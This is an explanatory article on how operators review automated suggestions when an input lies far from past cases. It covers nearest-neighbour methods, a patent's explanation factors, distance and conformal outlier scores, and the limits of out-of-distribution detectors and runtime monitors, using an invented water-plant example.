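# Reviewing AI suggestions when no past case is close: what to show the operator

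## When an automated suggestion has no close past case

Many automated systems propose an action and leave a person to decide whether to carry it out. Bank software may recommend that a loan officer refuse an application, and a driving system may recommend a left turn to the driver. The proposal is a *suggestion*, and the person who decides is the *operator*. Most such systems get their suggestions, directly or through training, from *past cases*, which are recorded inputs, each with the action someone took or the answer that turned out to be correct.

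The operator's job is hardest when no past case resembles the current input. The suggestion then rests on cases that may barely be relevant, and the operator has little to check it against. Engineers measure how different two inputs are by computing a *distance*, a single number derived from the inputs' features or from a model's internal representation of them. A *far input* is one whose nearest past cases are much more distant than is usual for that system. Researchers call it "out-of-distribution" or an "outlier".

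Far inputs have ordinary causes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists several: no set of records covers every situation, sensors break, conditions drift over time, and people sometimes build inputs to mislead a system. An input can also be far without being extreme. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) points out that a data set can have gaps in the middle, just as a large collection of dog photographs may lack a few breeds.

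### How a system draws a suggestion from past cases

The nearest-neighbour method is the most direct way to turn past cases into a suggestion. The system keeps the original records and, when a new input arrives, computes its distance to each one and retrieves the *k* closest, the *candidate cases*. It then combines their actions, by vote for categories or by average for numbers. With *k* set to 1, it copies the action of the nearest case. A small *k* lets one odd record sway the result, while a large *k* brings in cases from quite different situations. Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, favour the method because anyone can trace a suggestion back to the exact records that produced it.

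In this example, which uses invented figures, an imaginary water plant draws from a river and can switch to a reservoir. Each record holds the river's turbidity (cloudiness, measured in NTU), the water temperature, and whether the operator chose to KEEP the river intake or SWITCH to the reservoir. The system copies the action from the nearest past case, counting a difference of 10 NTU the same as a difference of 5 °C. Turbidity in the records ranges from 5 to 40 NTU. Today the river is at 90 NTU and 4 °C.

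| Case (invented) | Turbidity (NTU) | Temperature (°C) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's input | 90 | 4 | to be decided |
| A, the nearest | 40 | 6 | KEEP |
| B | 38 | 9 | KEEP |
| C | 35 | 5 | KEEP |
| E, the nearest SWITCH case | 30 | 18 | SWITCH |

The system suggests KEEP because A is the nearest case and its operator kept the intake open. But today's water is 50 NTU cloudier than in case A, and the records span only 35 NTU in total. The method still gives a suggestion because some stored case is always the nearest, however far away it is. Even a vote among A, B and C would be unanimous for KEEP, although the invented records contain no evidence about how the plant performs with water at 90 NTU.

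A trained model, such as a neural network, makes suggestions by applying a formula, not by looking up past cases. Training adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs match the recorded answers. The formula then gives an output for any input, even one unlike anything in the records. The model usually interpolates well among inputs similar to those in the records, but beyond them it extrapolates, which Valdenegro-Toro describes as "basically guessing". In his example, a model trained on points from a sine curve between −π and π follows the curve within that range but departs from it outside.

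A model can grow more confident as an input moves far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually stays inside one region, and from there the top class's lead over the others almost always grows with distance. The softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, which the pixels of an image cannot, although Hein and colleagues cite many reports of the same overconfidence on images. They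 also show that the overconfidence is not inevitable, since radial basis function networks, whose output depends on closeness to stored points, spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far away.

Newer models still have this problem. *OODBench* (2026), a test set for models that take both images and text, found that all the models it tested did significantly worse on its harder far images than on ordinary ones. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an example in which researchers asked the model Claude where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken, blurring the picture step by step. With heavy blur, Claude placed the bridge on Lake Como, and its stated confidence never fell below 60% at any step. Far inputs are also not necessarily easier to detect with a more accurate model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of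 one image classifier. Detection of far inputs improved with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and got slightly worse above that.

Language models guess instead of abstaining partly because of how developers score them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that if a wrong answer and no answer earn the same score, guessing has a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

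Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. An input is *ambiguous* when similar past cases point to different actions, and *novel* when there are no similar past cases. A split vote reveals ambiguity, but a novel input can still get a unanimous vote. This happens at the invented plant at 90 NTU, where the vote is misleading because an operator who sees only "3 of 3 cases: KEEP" cannot tell that none of those cases is similar.

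### Three choices and nine kinds of explanation

What can the operator do with a suggestion? Hazard and colleagues gave three options in their 2019 paper, written at the software company Diveplane: carry out the suggested action, carry out a different one, or take no action. In short, the operator can follow, replace or withhold. At the invented plant that means keeping the river intake, switching to the reservoir, or ordering neither until a laboratory has tested a sample. (*Abstention* is a different thing: there the system holds back its own suggestion and leaves the decision to the operator.)

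The same group had already applied for a patent, US10528877, on a procedure built around these options. In its first claim, as recorded online in RPX's *Explainable and automated decisions in computer-based reasoning systems*, the system receives an input, retrieves candidate cases and derives a suggested action from the actions in those cases. It returns the suggestion with a certainty score computed from *conviction*, a measure of how much the suggested case distorts the rest of the data when the system takes it out and puts it back. If the score passes a threshold, the system carries out the action; otherwise it supplies one or more *explanation factors*, items of information that help the operator judge the suggestion.

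The patent's abstract names nine groups of factors:

| Factor | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Most similar cases | The past cases closest to the one behind the suggestion, optionally with a conviction score for each |
| Action probabilities | The share of candidate cases with each action; closer cases can count for more |
| Excluding cases and distances | How far away the next cases lie once the system has set the very closest aside; a long way means thin data |
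| Archetype and counterfactual cases | An archetype is a clear-cut example of the suggested action, far from every case with another action. A *counterfactual case* is a real past case similar to the input in which someone took a different action |
| Feature residuals | The typical error when the system hides one feature of the nearby cases and predicts it from the rest |
| Regional model complexity | How disorderly the nearby cases are, for instance whether their values vary widely |
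| Fractional dimensionality | How many small boxes it takes to cover the nearby cases as the boxes shrink, another gauge of complexity |
| Prediction conviction | How surprising the prediction is compared with the average, as a stand-in for its accuracy |
| Feature prediction contribution | How much each feature mattered to the suggestion |

The last of these is also useful when the input is close to past cases. *Explainable and Automated Decisions in Computer-Based Reasoning Systems* (Hazard, Fusting and Resnick, 2022), a continuation of the patent, gives the example of a loan decision that turns out to depend on the applicant's height. A person should review such a decision before it goes out.

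The continuation also gives an example of action probabilities, in which nine candidate cases split five, three and one among actions A, B and C. The unweighted shares are 55.6%, 33% and 11.1%. When each case counts in inverse proportion to its distance, the shares become 54.7%, 32.5% and 12.7%. This weighting depends only on how the candidates' distances compare with one another, so multiplying all nine by a hundred would leave the percentages unchanged. An operator therefore cannot tell from an action probability that the whole group is far away.

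That matters because the procedure sends the operator an explanation only when the certainty score misses the threshold; otherwise, the system can act without any review. The continuation allows other quantities to replace the certainty score, including the action probability, with possible thresholds of 25%, 50% and 90%. At the invented plant, the action probability of KEEP is 100%, so on that test alone the system would leave the river intake open without anyone reviewing the 90 NTU reading.

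A different check in the continuation would catch it. The system compares each feature of the input with that feature's range among the nearby cases and reports any value outside that range. Cases A, B and C span 35 to 40 NTU and 5 to 9 °C, and today's input falls outside both ranges, by 50 NTU and 1 °C. The patent allows checks to be combined, for example by permitting automatic action only if certainty is high and no feature is out of range. It does not specify which combination a plant should use, and the factors can support opposite decisions on the same input.

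The paper and the patent both propose this scheme, but neither reports a test with operators. The 2019 paper reports results on data sets. Across 78 classification problems, the group's refinements raised the accuracy of nearest neighbours from 0.76 to 0.78, compared with 0.79 for a random forest, a standard alternative. Across 97 problems with numerical answers, they raised the r-squared score (where 1 is a perfect fit) from 0.53 to 0.66, compared with 0.77 for the random forest. Hazard and colleagues remark that nearest neighbours often does worse than other methods at extrapolation, which an input far from past cases requires. These figures measure the quality of the suggestions, and it would take experiments with people to find out whether operators decide better with nine kinds of explanation than with none.

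### Far from the machine's data, or new to the person

Such experiments have to distinguish inputs that are far from the machine's data from inputs that are unfamiliar to the person, since "unusual" can mean either. At the invented plant, a veteran who worked through a great flood before the plant kept digital records would find 90 NTU familiar, though no stored case is close to it. The records cover 38 NTU well, but a recruit in the first week would still find it strange. The veteran can add experience that the system lacks. If the recruit is on duty when the river reaches 90 NTU, neither the recruit nor the system has a similar case to draw on, and handing the decision to the recruit does not supply the missing experience.

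Studies often vary how familiar a case is to the machine or to the person, but not both. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared people working with a machine against the machine alone, sorting examples by whether they fell inside or outside the machine's data, not by the participants' experience. The teams did worse than the machine on examples inside its data. On examples outside it, the results were mixed and the teams still failed to beat the machine, but the gap was smaller. That is mildly encouraging, though a gap can shrink just because the machine does worse, without people contributing more.

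The person reviewing the suggestion gets even less attention. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which recruited novices. The whole task was presumably new to most of those participants, whether or not an input resembled past cases, so I would be cautious about applying their results to an experienced operator who meets one strange reading among thousands of ordinary ones.

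### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the better team

A person reviewing a suggestion can err by following a wrong one, which is *over-reliance*, or by rejecting a right one, which is *under-reliance*. The distinction goes back to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called these errors the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recounts. At the invented plant today, an operator who follows the suggestion to KEEP over-relies if the right action is SWITCH. An operator who switches instead under-relies if the right action is KEEP.

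Raees and Papangelis use the term *appropriate reliance* only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An operator's rate of agreement with the system doesn't measure this, because someone who accepts every suggestion never under-relies and will appear to do well as long as the system happens to be right. Under-reliance and over-reliance both occur in practice, sometimes in the same people. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel*, participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7%.

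Applying either label requires knowing the right answer, which nobody may ever learn when the input is far from every past case. For example, an operator at the hypothetical plant who switches to the reservoir will not find out what would have happened if the plant had kept using river water.

The usual standard is that person and machine together should beat both the person alone and the machine alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, distinguishes it from augmentation, where the pair beats the unaided person. If the pair beats the person but loses to the machine, the review reduces accuracy. The meta-analysis found no synergy on average, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives the number of experiments behind that result as 106.

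*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked the requirements for a default judgment, a court's ruling against a party who never responded. Reviewers who saw AI recommendations generally did better than unaided reviewers or the AI alone. They accepted some incorrect recommendations where unaided reviewers got the answer right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains outweighed the losses.

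In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from nine sources to people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and used each side's confidence to choose whose answer to take. The combination scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain from combining them. The model's confidence was also about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it gave little help in finding those questions.

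Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The improvement was largest where the model's suggestions were correct (17.4 percentage points). The 5.3-point rise where they were wrong was not statistically significant. There is therefore no clear evidence that people became better at rejecting bad suggestions, which is what operators most often need to do when an input is far from any past case.

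## Measuring how far an input is from past cases

To score how unusual an input is, a system can put the features on a common scale, compute the distance from the input to each past case, average the distances to the *k* nearest cases, and compare that average with the same average for ordinary inputs. A poor choice by the engineers at any of these steps can make an unusual input look ordinary.

### From features to a score

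Features come in different units, so without scaling, the feature with the largest numbers dominates the distance. Hazard and colleagues warn that nearest-neighbour methods lose accuracy when the scales do not match the features' relevance. The invented water plant counts 10 NTU of turbidity the same as 5 °C, so the system divides turbidity differences by 10 and temperature differences by 5. That ratio is a judgement about water treatment, and it can change the suggestion. Suppose the river is at 30 NTU and 13 °C on an ordinary day. Of the four past cases listed earlier, E is the nearest, and its operator switched to the reservoir. If the plant counted 50 NTU the same as 5 °C, B would be the nearest, and its operator kept the river intake open.

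The most familiar distance formula is the Euclidean one: square the scaled differences, add them and take the square root. For today's invented input of 90 NTU and 4 °C, it gives these results:

| Past case (invented) | Turbidity difference, scaled | Temperature difference, scaled | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.02 |
| B | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.30 |
| C | 5.5 | 0.2 | 5.50 |

The mean of the three distances is 5.27. Nearly all of it comes from turbidity, which accounts for 25 of the 25.16 units of squared distance to case A.

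Other formulas can rank the same cases differently. Adding the scaled differences without squaring them makes C (5.7) closer than B (6.2). Hazard and colleagues propose a less common formula, the geometric mean, which multiplies the differences together and takes a root. Changing the units doesn't change its ranking, so nobody has to choose a scale. But an exact match on one feature makes the product zero. A past case at 20 NTU and 4 °C would be at distance zero from today's flood because the temperatures are identical.

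Their remedy is to replace each difference with the difference expected given the error in the data. For example, two readings of 100, each with a standard deviation of 10, have an expected difference of 11.3. This removes the zeros, but a close match on one feature can still offset a large gap on another. If the plant's thermometer had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the case at 20 NTU would still rank as nearer to today's input than case A at 40 NTU. The Euclidean formula is safer for finding far inputs because one large difference is enough to make the distance large.

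Averaging the distances to several nearby cases protects the score from a single bad record. Suppose someone once typed 90 NTU instead of 9.0, leaving a false record at 90 NTU and 5 °C. That record would be only 0.2 away from today's input, but the average distance to the three nearest cases would still be 3.50.

### What counts as normal

A score of 5.27 means little until someone compares it with the scores of ordinary inputs. One way to do this is with a *conformal p-value*, which *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies in detail. The engineer holds some ordinary inputs out of the stored cases and scores each one the same way as a new input. If *m* of the *n* held-out inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (1 + *m*) / (*n* + 1). At the invented plant, none of the 199 held-out inputs scores 5.27 or higher, so the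 p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

This reasoning holds for any distribution of the data. If today's input were ordinary, it would be equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it would rank at the top one time in 200. A system that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will therefore flag at most 5% of ordinary inputs, on average. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower bound, which shows that with 199 held-out inputs and no tied scores, the average is exactly 5%.

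The p-value is not the probability that the input is ordinary, and its guarantee depends on the held-out inputs being typical of what the system will meet. Summer readings, for example, are a poor guide to what is normal in winter. Near-duplicates can also make the held-out scores too low. If the plant takes a reading every minute and holds out readings at random, each one will have an almost identical neighbour among the stored cases, and new readings from ordinary days will look unusual by comparison. Holding out whole days avoids this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits its landing photographs by runway, because images of the same runway are too alike.

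*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that unusual cases left among the held-out inputs usually inflate the p-values, so the system misses more far inputs. If the plant's held-out inputs included four flood readings that scored above 5.27, today's p-value would rise from 0.005 to 0.025.

The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets an engineer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that an engineer has only one such set, and an unlucky one may lead the system to flag too many ordinary inputs for as long as it is in use. They construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of engineers, though these detect fewer unusual inputs. They also warn against combining many p-values with Fisher's method, a standard test of whether anything in a batch is unusual. Because the p-values all depend on the same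 held-out inputs, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when there are three new inputs for every held-out one.

### Conviction and two cheaper signals

Hazard and colleagues measure surprise differently. They take the harmonic mean of the distances (the number of distances divided by the sum of their reciprocals) and call it the *distance contribution*. For today's input at the plant it is 5.26, computed from the unrounded distances. They divide this by the *residual* *r*, the typical error when the system predicts a case's features from its neighbours, to get the *surprisal*. The formula assumes that distances follow an exponential distribution with mean *r*. The probability of a distance contribution of at least φ is then e^(−φ/*r*), and the surprisal is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or φ/*r*.

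*Conviction* is the average surprisal divided by the surprisal of the input. A conviction of 1 is average, and a value close to 0 means the input is very surprising. If the usual distance contribution at the invented plant is 0.4 and the residuals are equal everywhere, the residuals cancel and today's conviction is 0.4 / 5.26 = 0.076. Today's input is then about 13 times as surprising as an average one.

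This measure is compact but has weaknesses that the conformal p-value lacks. With a residual of 0.4, the exponential formula puts the probability of today's distance at about two in a million. The 199 held-out inputs are too few to support such a precise estimate, which comes almost entirely from the assumed distribution. Poor predictions also make an input look less surprising. If the residual near today's input were twice the usual size, conviction would double to 0.15. The harmonic mean also depends heavily on the smallest distance, so the mistyped record at 90 NTU would cut the distance contribution from 5.26 to 0.56 and raise conviction to 0.72, close to average.

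Hazard and colleagues call this version *prediction conviction*. Their *familiarity conviction* measures how much a point disturbs the overall pattern of distances in the data, which is closer to the measure in their patent. The two can differ for the same point. If the stored cases form a regular grid, a new point beside one of them is easy to predict, so its prediction conviction is high, but its familiarity conviction is low because it breaks the even spacing. An operator who sees "conviction" on a screen needs to know which measure it is.

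Two other signals from the same paper need less calculation. One is the out-of-range check that their patent also uses. With only three nearby cases, this check will often flag ordinary inputs. If each nearby case is equally likely to lie above or below the input on a given feature, all three will lie on the same side a quarter of the time. With two independent features, at least one will be out of range for about 44% of ordinary inputs. The range across all the records is a better standard, but the check will still miss unusual combinations, such as a temperature common in summer with a turbidity recorded only in winter.

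The other signal is the distance to the nearest cases left after the system removes the closest ones. This catches the mistyped record, because the next case after it is 5.02 away.

### Distance for images and text

Images don't come with measurements, such as turbidity, that can be compared directly. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Researchers instead measure distance in a model's internal representation. A neural network that classifies images converts each one into a list of numbers (1,024 in SwinV2-B, a common model) before it computes the class scores. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar lists.

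*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes and improves a leading measure, the *Mahalanobis distance*. The engineer runs the training images through the network and computes the average list for each class, along with a covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary around those averages and how they vary together. The distance from a new image to a class then gives less weight to differences in directions where ordinary images vary a lot, so no separate scaling is needed. The image's score is its distance to the nearest class average. Another common method uses the distance to the nearest training images, as at the water plant.

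Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance works well with some networks and badly with others. They set the threshold so that each detector accepted 95% of ordinary images, then measured how many images of unfamiliar things it accepted. With SwinV2-B, the detector accepted 58.2% of them, but with another network that classified ordinary images slightly less accurately, it accepted only 31.3%. SwinV2-B did badly because images that it represented as short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector could miss them even though they look nothing like the training data.

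One fix is to divide each vector by its length before computing anything else. This consistently improved detection across 44 networks. The best combination set a new record on the test but still accepted 18.4% of the unfamiliar images.

Distance works similarly for text. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, trained models to classify scanned documents while leaving out one class, such as memos, and then tested whether distance picked out the missing class. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen far input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For memos, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937 and nearest neighbours scored 0.924. A more elaborate detector, which switched off parts of the model and measured how its output changed, did no better. But on newsgroup posts, every detector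 scored close to guessing (0.51 to 0.60) when the missing topic was Mac hardware, presumably because those posts resemble posts on other computing topics.

### How distance misleads

Irrelevant features add noise to the distance, sometimes enough to make it useless. If the invented plant also stored the serial number of each sample bottle, every new sample would have a higher number than all the past ones, so every new input would look far from past cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this effect in four image classifiers. When they kept only the parts of the representation that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. An engineer cannot select these parts in advance, because the parts that worked best for one set of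 unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

Having many features can also hide a large difference in one of them. Suppose the plant recorded 100 more features, all unrelated to water quality and each with a standard deviation of 1 after scaling. Between two ordinary records, these features alone would add about 200 to the squared distance, give or take 28. Today's extreme turbidity adds only 25, which is within that normal variation. Hazard and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest counting how many neighbours two inputs share, or using formulas closer to the geometric mean. Having many dimensions also makes it harder to define when an input lies outside the data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, cite a finding that in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, even ordinary test images almost never fall inside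 the region that the training images enclose.

A fact that nobody recorded cannot affect the distance. If a lorry spilled solvent into the river upstream of the plant, turbidity and temperature might not change, and the system would still find plenty of close past cases. Distances computed inside a trained model can similarly miss differences the model never learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

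The European aviation regulator distinguishes between monitoring a running system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that engineers lack a monitor for the representation, and proposes one. The proposed monitor checks for the features that the network's estimate has been shown to depend on and discards the estimate if they are missing, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident.

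Some detectors respond to the wrong property. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal states to find unusual texts. One of them separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.530, so the detector had mostly been responding to length.

Saghir also found cases in which distance ranked the texts backwards. In a collection of tweets, hateful ones tended to be *closer* to the centre of the normal tweets than other normal tweets were, giving an AUROC of 0.444. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain information that helps separate the two groups. The average hateful tweet was further from the centre than the average normal one, but the hateful tweets formed a tight cluster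 while the normal ones were widely scattered, and many normal tweets were further out. The same thing happened with ironic tweets (0.435). Distance ranked spam and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards in the right order, and ten further evaluations produced no clear reversals, so the problem is not general.

Even a perfect distance measure would miss ambiguous inputs, because they are close to past cases, but those cases had different actions. Comparing an input's distances to cases with different actions is a better way to find them. A large distance also doesn't mean the AI's suggestion is wrong, since a model can be right about an input far from anything in its training data.

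### Does far mean wrong?

A model does not necessarily fail on an unfamiliar input. Valdenegro-Toro writes that a model given an input it was not trained on "will answer incorrectly", but he also notes that some researchers work on making models generalise to such inputs. A distance score would also detect errors if far inputs always led to wrong suggestions and ordinary inputs always led to right ones.

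Guérin and colleagues showed that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not a reliable way to detect a network's errors. When they brightened a set of photographs by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened photographs would have discarded four right answers for every wrong one. Because they knew which test images came from outside the training data, they could also simulate a perfect detector. In most tests with images of unfamiliar things, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

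A perfect detector of far inputs would catch a much smaller share of the system's errors where far inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are far, and the system gets all of those wrong, along with 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 595 errors, of which the detector would catch 100, or 17%.

Li, Lu and colleagues make a different criticism, that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Distance-based detectors measure whether the model's representation of the input is unusual, so they fail on the dogs that look like cats. Confidence-based detectors measure whether the model has low confidence in its choice of label, which causes trouble with photographs that contain several objects. These are ordinary images, but the model's confidence is low because several labels are correct. The detectors could barely distinguish them from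 images of unfamiliar things (an AUROC of about 0.6).

The researchers then considered the usual remedies:

- Adding the two kinds of score together helped with some models and data sets but not consistently.
- Training on examples of unusual images improved detection in most tests, but it reduced accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images by more than 10%.
- Adding an "other" class worked only when the unusual images in training resembled those in the test.
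- Estimating uncertainty about the model's own parameters, for example by training several models and comparing them, becomes less useful as ordinary data accumulate, because that uncertainty shrinks while unfamiliar inputs keep arriving.
- Larger models did better, but for the largest one an error of over 5% remained that no method based on its representation could remove.
- Models that estimate how probable an input is under the ordinary data did not solve the problem either. In one experiment, making such a model fit the ordinary data less well steadily improved its detection.

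Later work mostly supports this criticism, with some corrections. Balachandran found the same gap in documents and text, where a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the unusual class could pick it out with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. For memos, though, the gap was small (0.985 against 0.937 for the Mahalanobis distance). Balachandran also showed that a flawed test can make a detector appear to fail. One detector scored 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing, because the training data included memos, so they were familiar. When the memos were removed from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites evidence of a trade-off between detecting slightly unusual inputs and very unusual ones, as well as proofs that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general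 without assumptions about what they are like.

If being far from past cases and being wrong are different things, a system can score them separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accepting a prediction only if the input seems familiar and the model is confident. They report large gains on very unusual images but only marginal gains on slightly unusual ones. Their main measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. An engineer, who has to set the thresholds beforehand, may gain less. There are still good reasons to use separate scores. Krumpl and colleagues found that the model's top class probability depends strongly on whether its answer is correct, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which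 methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did poorly at detecting errors.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network they had trained to find the runway in images taken during landing. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor flagged images whose brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, visual complexity) or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The network was wrong on about 21% of the flagged images, so a flag hardly raised the chance of an error. A second monitor flagged images that produced unusual values inside the network, and the network was wrong on about 38% of those. A third checked the aircraft's position and angle. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the network had been right about them.

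The results changed when the researchers damaged the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor of image properties flagged every one, while the monitor inside the network caught only about 6% of the errors. Checking how unusual the input is was therefore almost useless for finding errors on fairly normal images, but very useful when conditions had changed completely. Today's reading at the invented plant is more like the second situation. Even there, the distance shows only that the plant has no evidence from past cases that KEEP is right, not that KEEP is wrong.

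### Why most flags can be false alarms

A detector can perform well on both far and ordinary inputs and still produce mostly false alarms when far inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of a system's 10,000 inputs are far. A detector that catches 90% of the far inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
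| Ordinary inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are right. If far inputs were ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. Even a right flag shows only that the input is far from past cases, not that the system's suggestion is wrong. If the system's suggestions are correct for half of the far inputs, 45 of the 585 flags mark a far input with a wrong suggestion.

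The AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common far inputs are. A conformal threshold of 5% does not prevent it either, because the threshold limits the share of ordinary inputs that are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. To limit that share, Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is small enough for its place in the list, and flags that input and all those before it. To keep false alarms to an average of 10% of flags among 10,000 inputs, the *k*-th smallest p-value is small enough if it is at most 0.1 × *k* / 10,000.

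The procedure needs many held-out inputs. With 199, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, and at least 500 inputs would need that p-value before the procedure flagged anything. We would expect only about 140 to have it, including the 90 detectable far inputs and about 50 ordinary ones. Even if those 90 far inputs scored higher than every held-out input, the plant would need about 1,000 held-out inputs for the procedure to work at all.

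Raising an alarm only when two signals agree can also reduce false alarms. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of failures in robots that lift and place objects, reports that detectors of unfamiliar inputs tend to raise the alarm too early in a task. It describes FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the robot's view is unfamiliar and its planned actions are also unusually uncertain, with a conformal threshold for each. If two detectors each behaved like the one in the table and made their mistakes independently, both would flag 81 far inputs and about 25 ordinary ones, so 76% of alarms would be right. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Requiring agreement also misses more far inputs. Dario and colleagues instead rejected an image if any one monitor flagged it, which caught more errors but produced more false alarms. The better choice depends on whether missing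 a far input does more harm than reviewing an input needlessly.

### What to display

A raw distance such as 5.27 is a poor measure to show an operator because changing the scaling, the formula or *k* would alter it even if the river stayed the same. Conviction is easier to read because 1 is always average, but the operator still has to learn what 0.076 means. A percentile needs less explanation. The display can describe the reading as "further from past cases than all 199 ordinary readings we compared it with."

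A percentile cannot distinguish between inputs beyond the most extreme held-out one. At the invented plant, a reading of 60 NTU and 4 °C would have a mean distance of 2.32. If no held-out input scored that high, this reading would get the same percentile as today's 90 NTU reading. The display should therefore also show which feature is responsible and how it compares with the records: "Turbidity is 90 NTU. The highest in the records is 40 NTU." The operator can check that statement against the instrument and may notice a broken sensor, which no distance score could identify. The raw distance can stay in the log for engineers.

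Naming a feature is harder with images and text, since the numbers in a model's representation have no everyday meaning. The display can sometimes name a simple property instead, such as an image's brightness or a text's length. If an image is far from past cases but all its simple properties are normal, the display can show only the percentile and perhaps the nearest past images.

The wording should also not imply that an unusual input means a wrong suggestion. "Unlike past cases" is accurate, but "probably wrong" would need evidence of how often the system errs on inputs at that distance. A plant that has kept such records can show the operator how many earlier flags there were, how many marked inputs that really were unusual, and how many of the flagged suggestions were wrong. Finding out how operators respond to a flag requires experiments with them.

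## Warning the operator that a case is unusual

Warning operators that an input is far from any past case is useful only if they would otherwise overlook such inputs or respond to them badly. Experiments suggest that unaided people often respond badly, usually by treating these inputs too much like ordinary ones. Accurate warnings reduced this error in online experiments. There is much less evidence about operators who have seen many false warnings.

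### Do people notice far inputs on their own?

Suppose software at the invented water plant also suggests a dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump so that filters can remove it. The suggested dose is 1 mg/L too low on ordinary days and 15 mg/L too low during floods, which are far inputs. An operator who worked only on ordinary days could learn to add 1 mg/L, and one who worked only during floods could learn to add 15. If an operator works in both conditions and adds 6 mg/L every time, the dose is 5 mg/L too high on ordinary days and 9 mg/L too low during floods.

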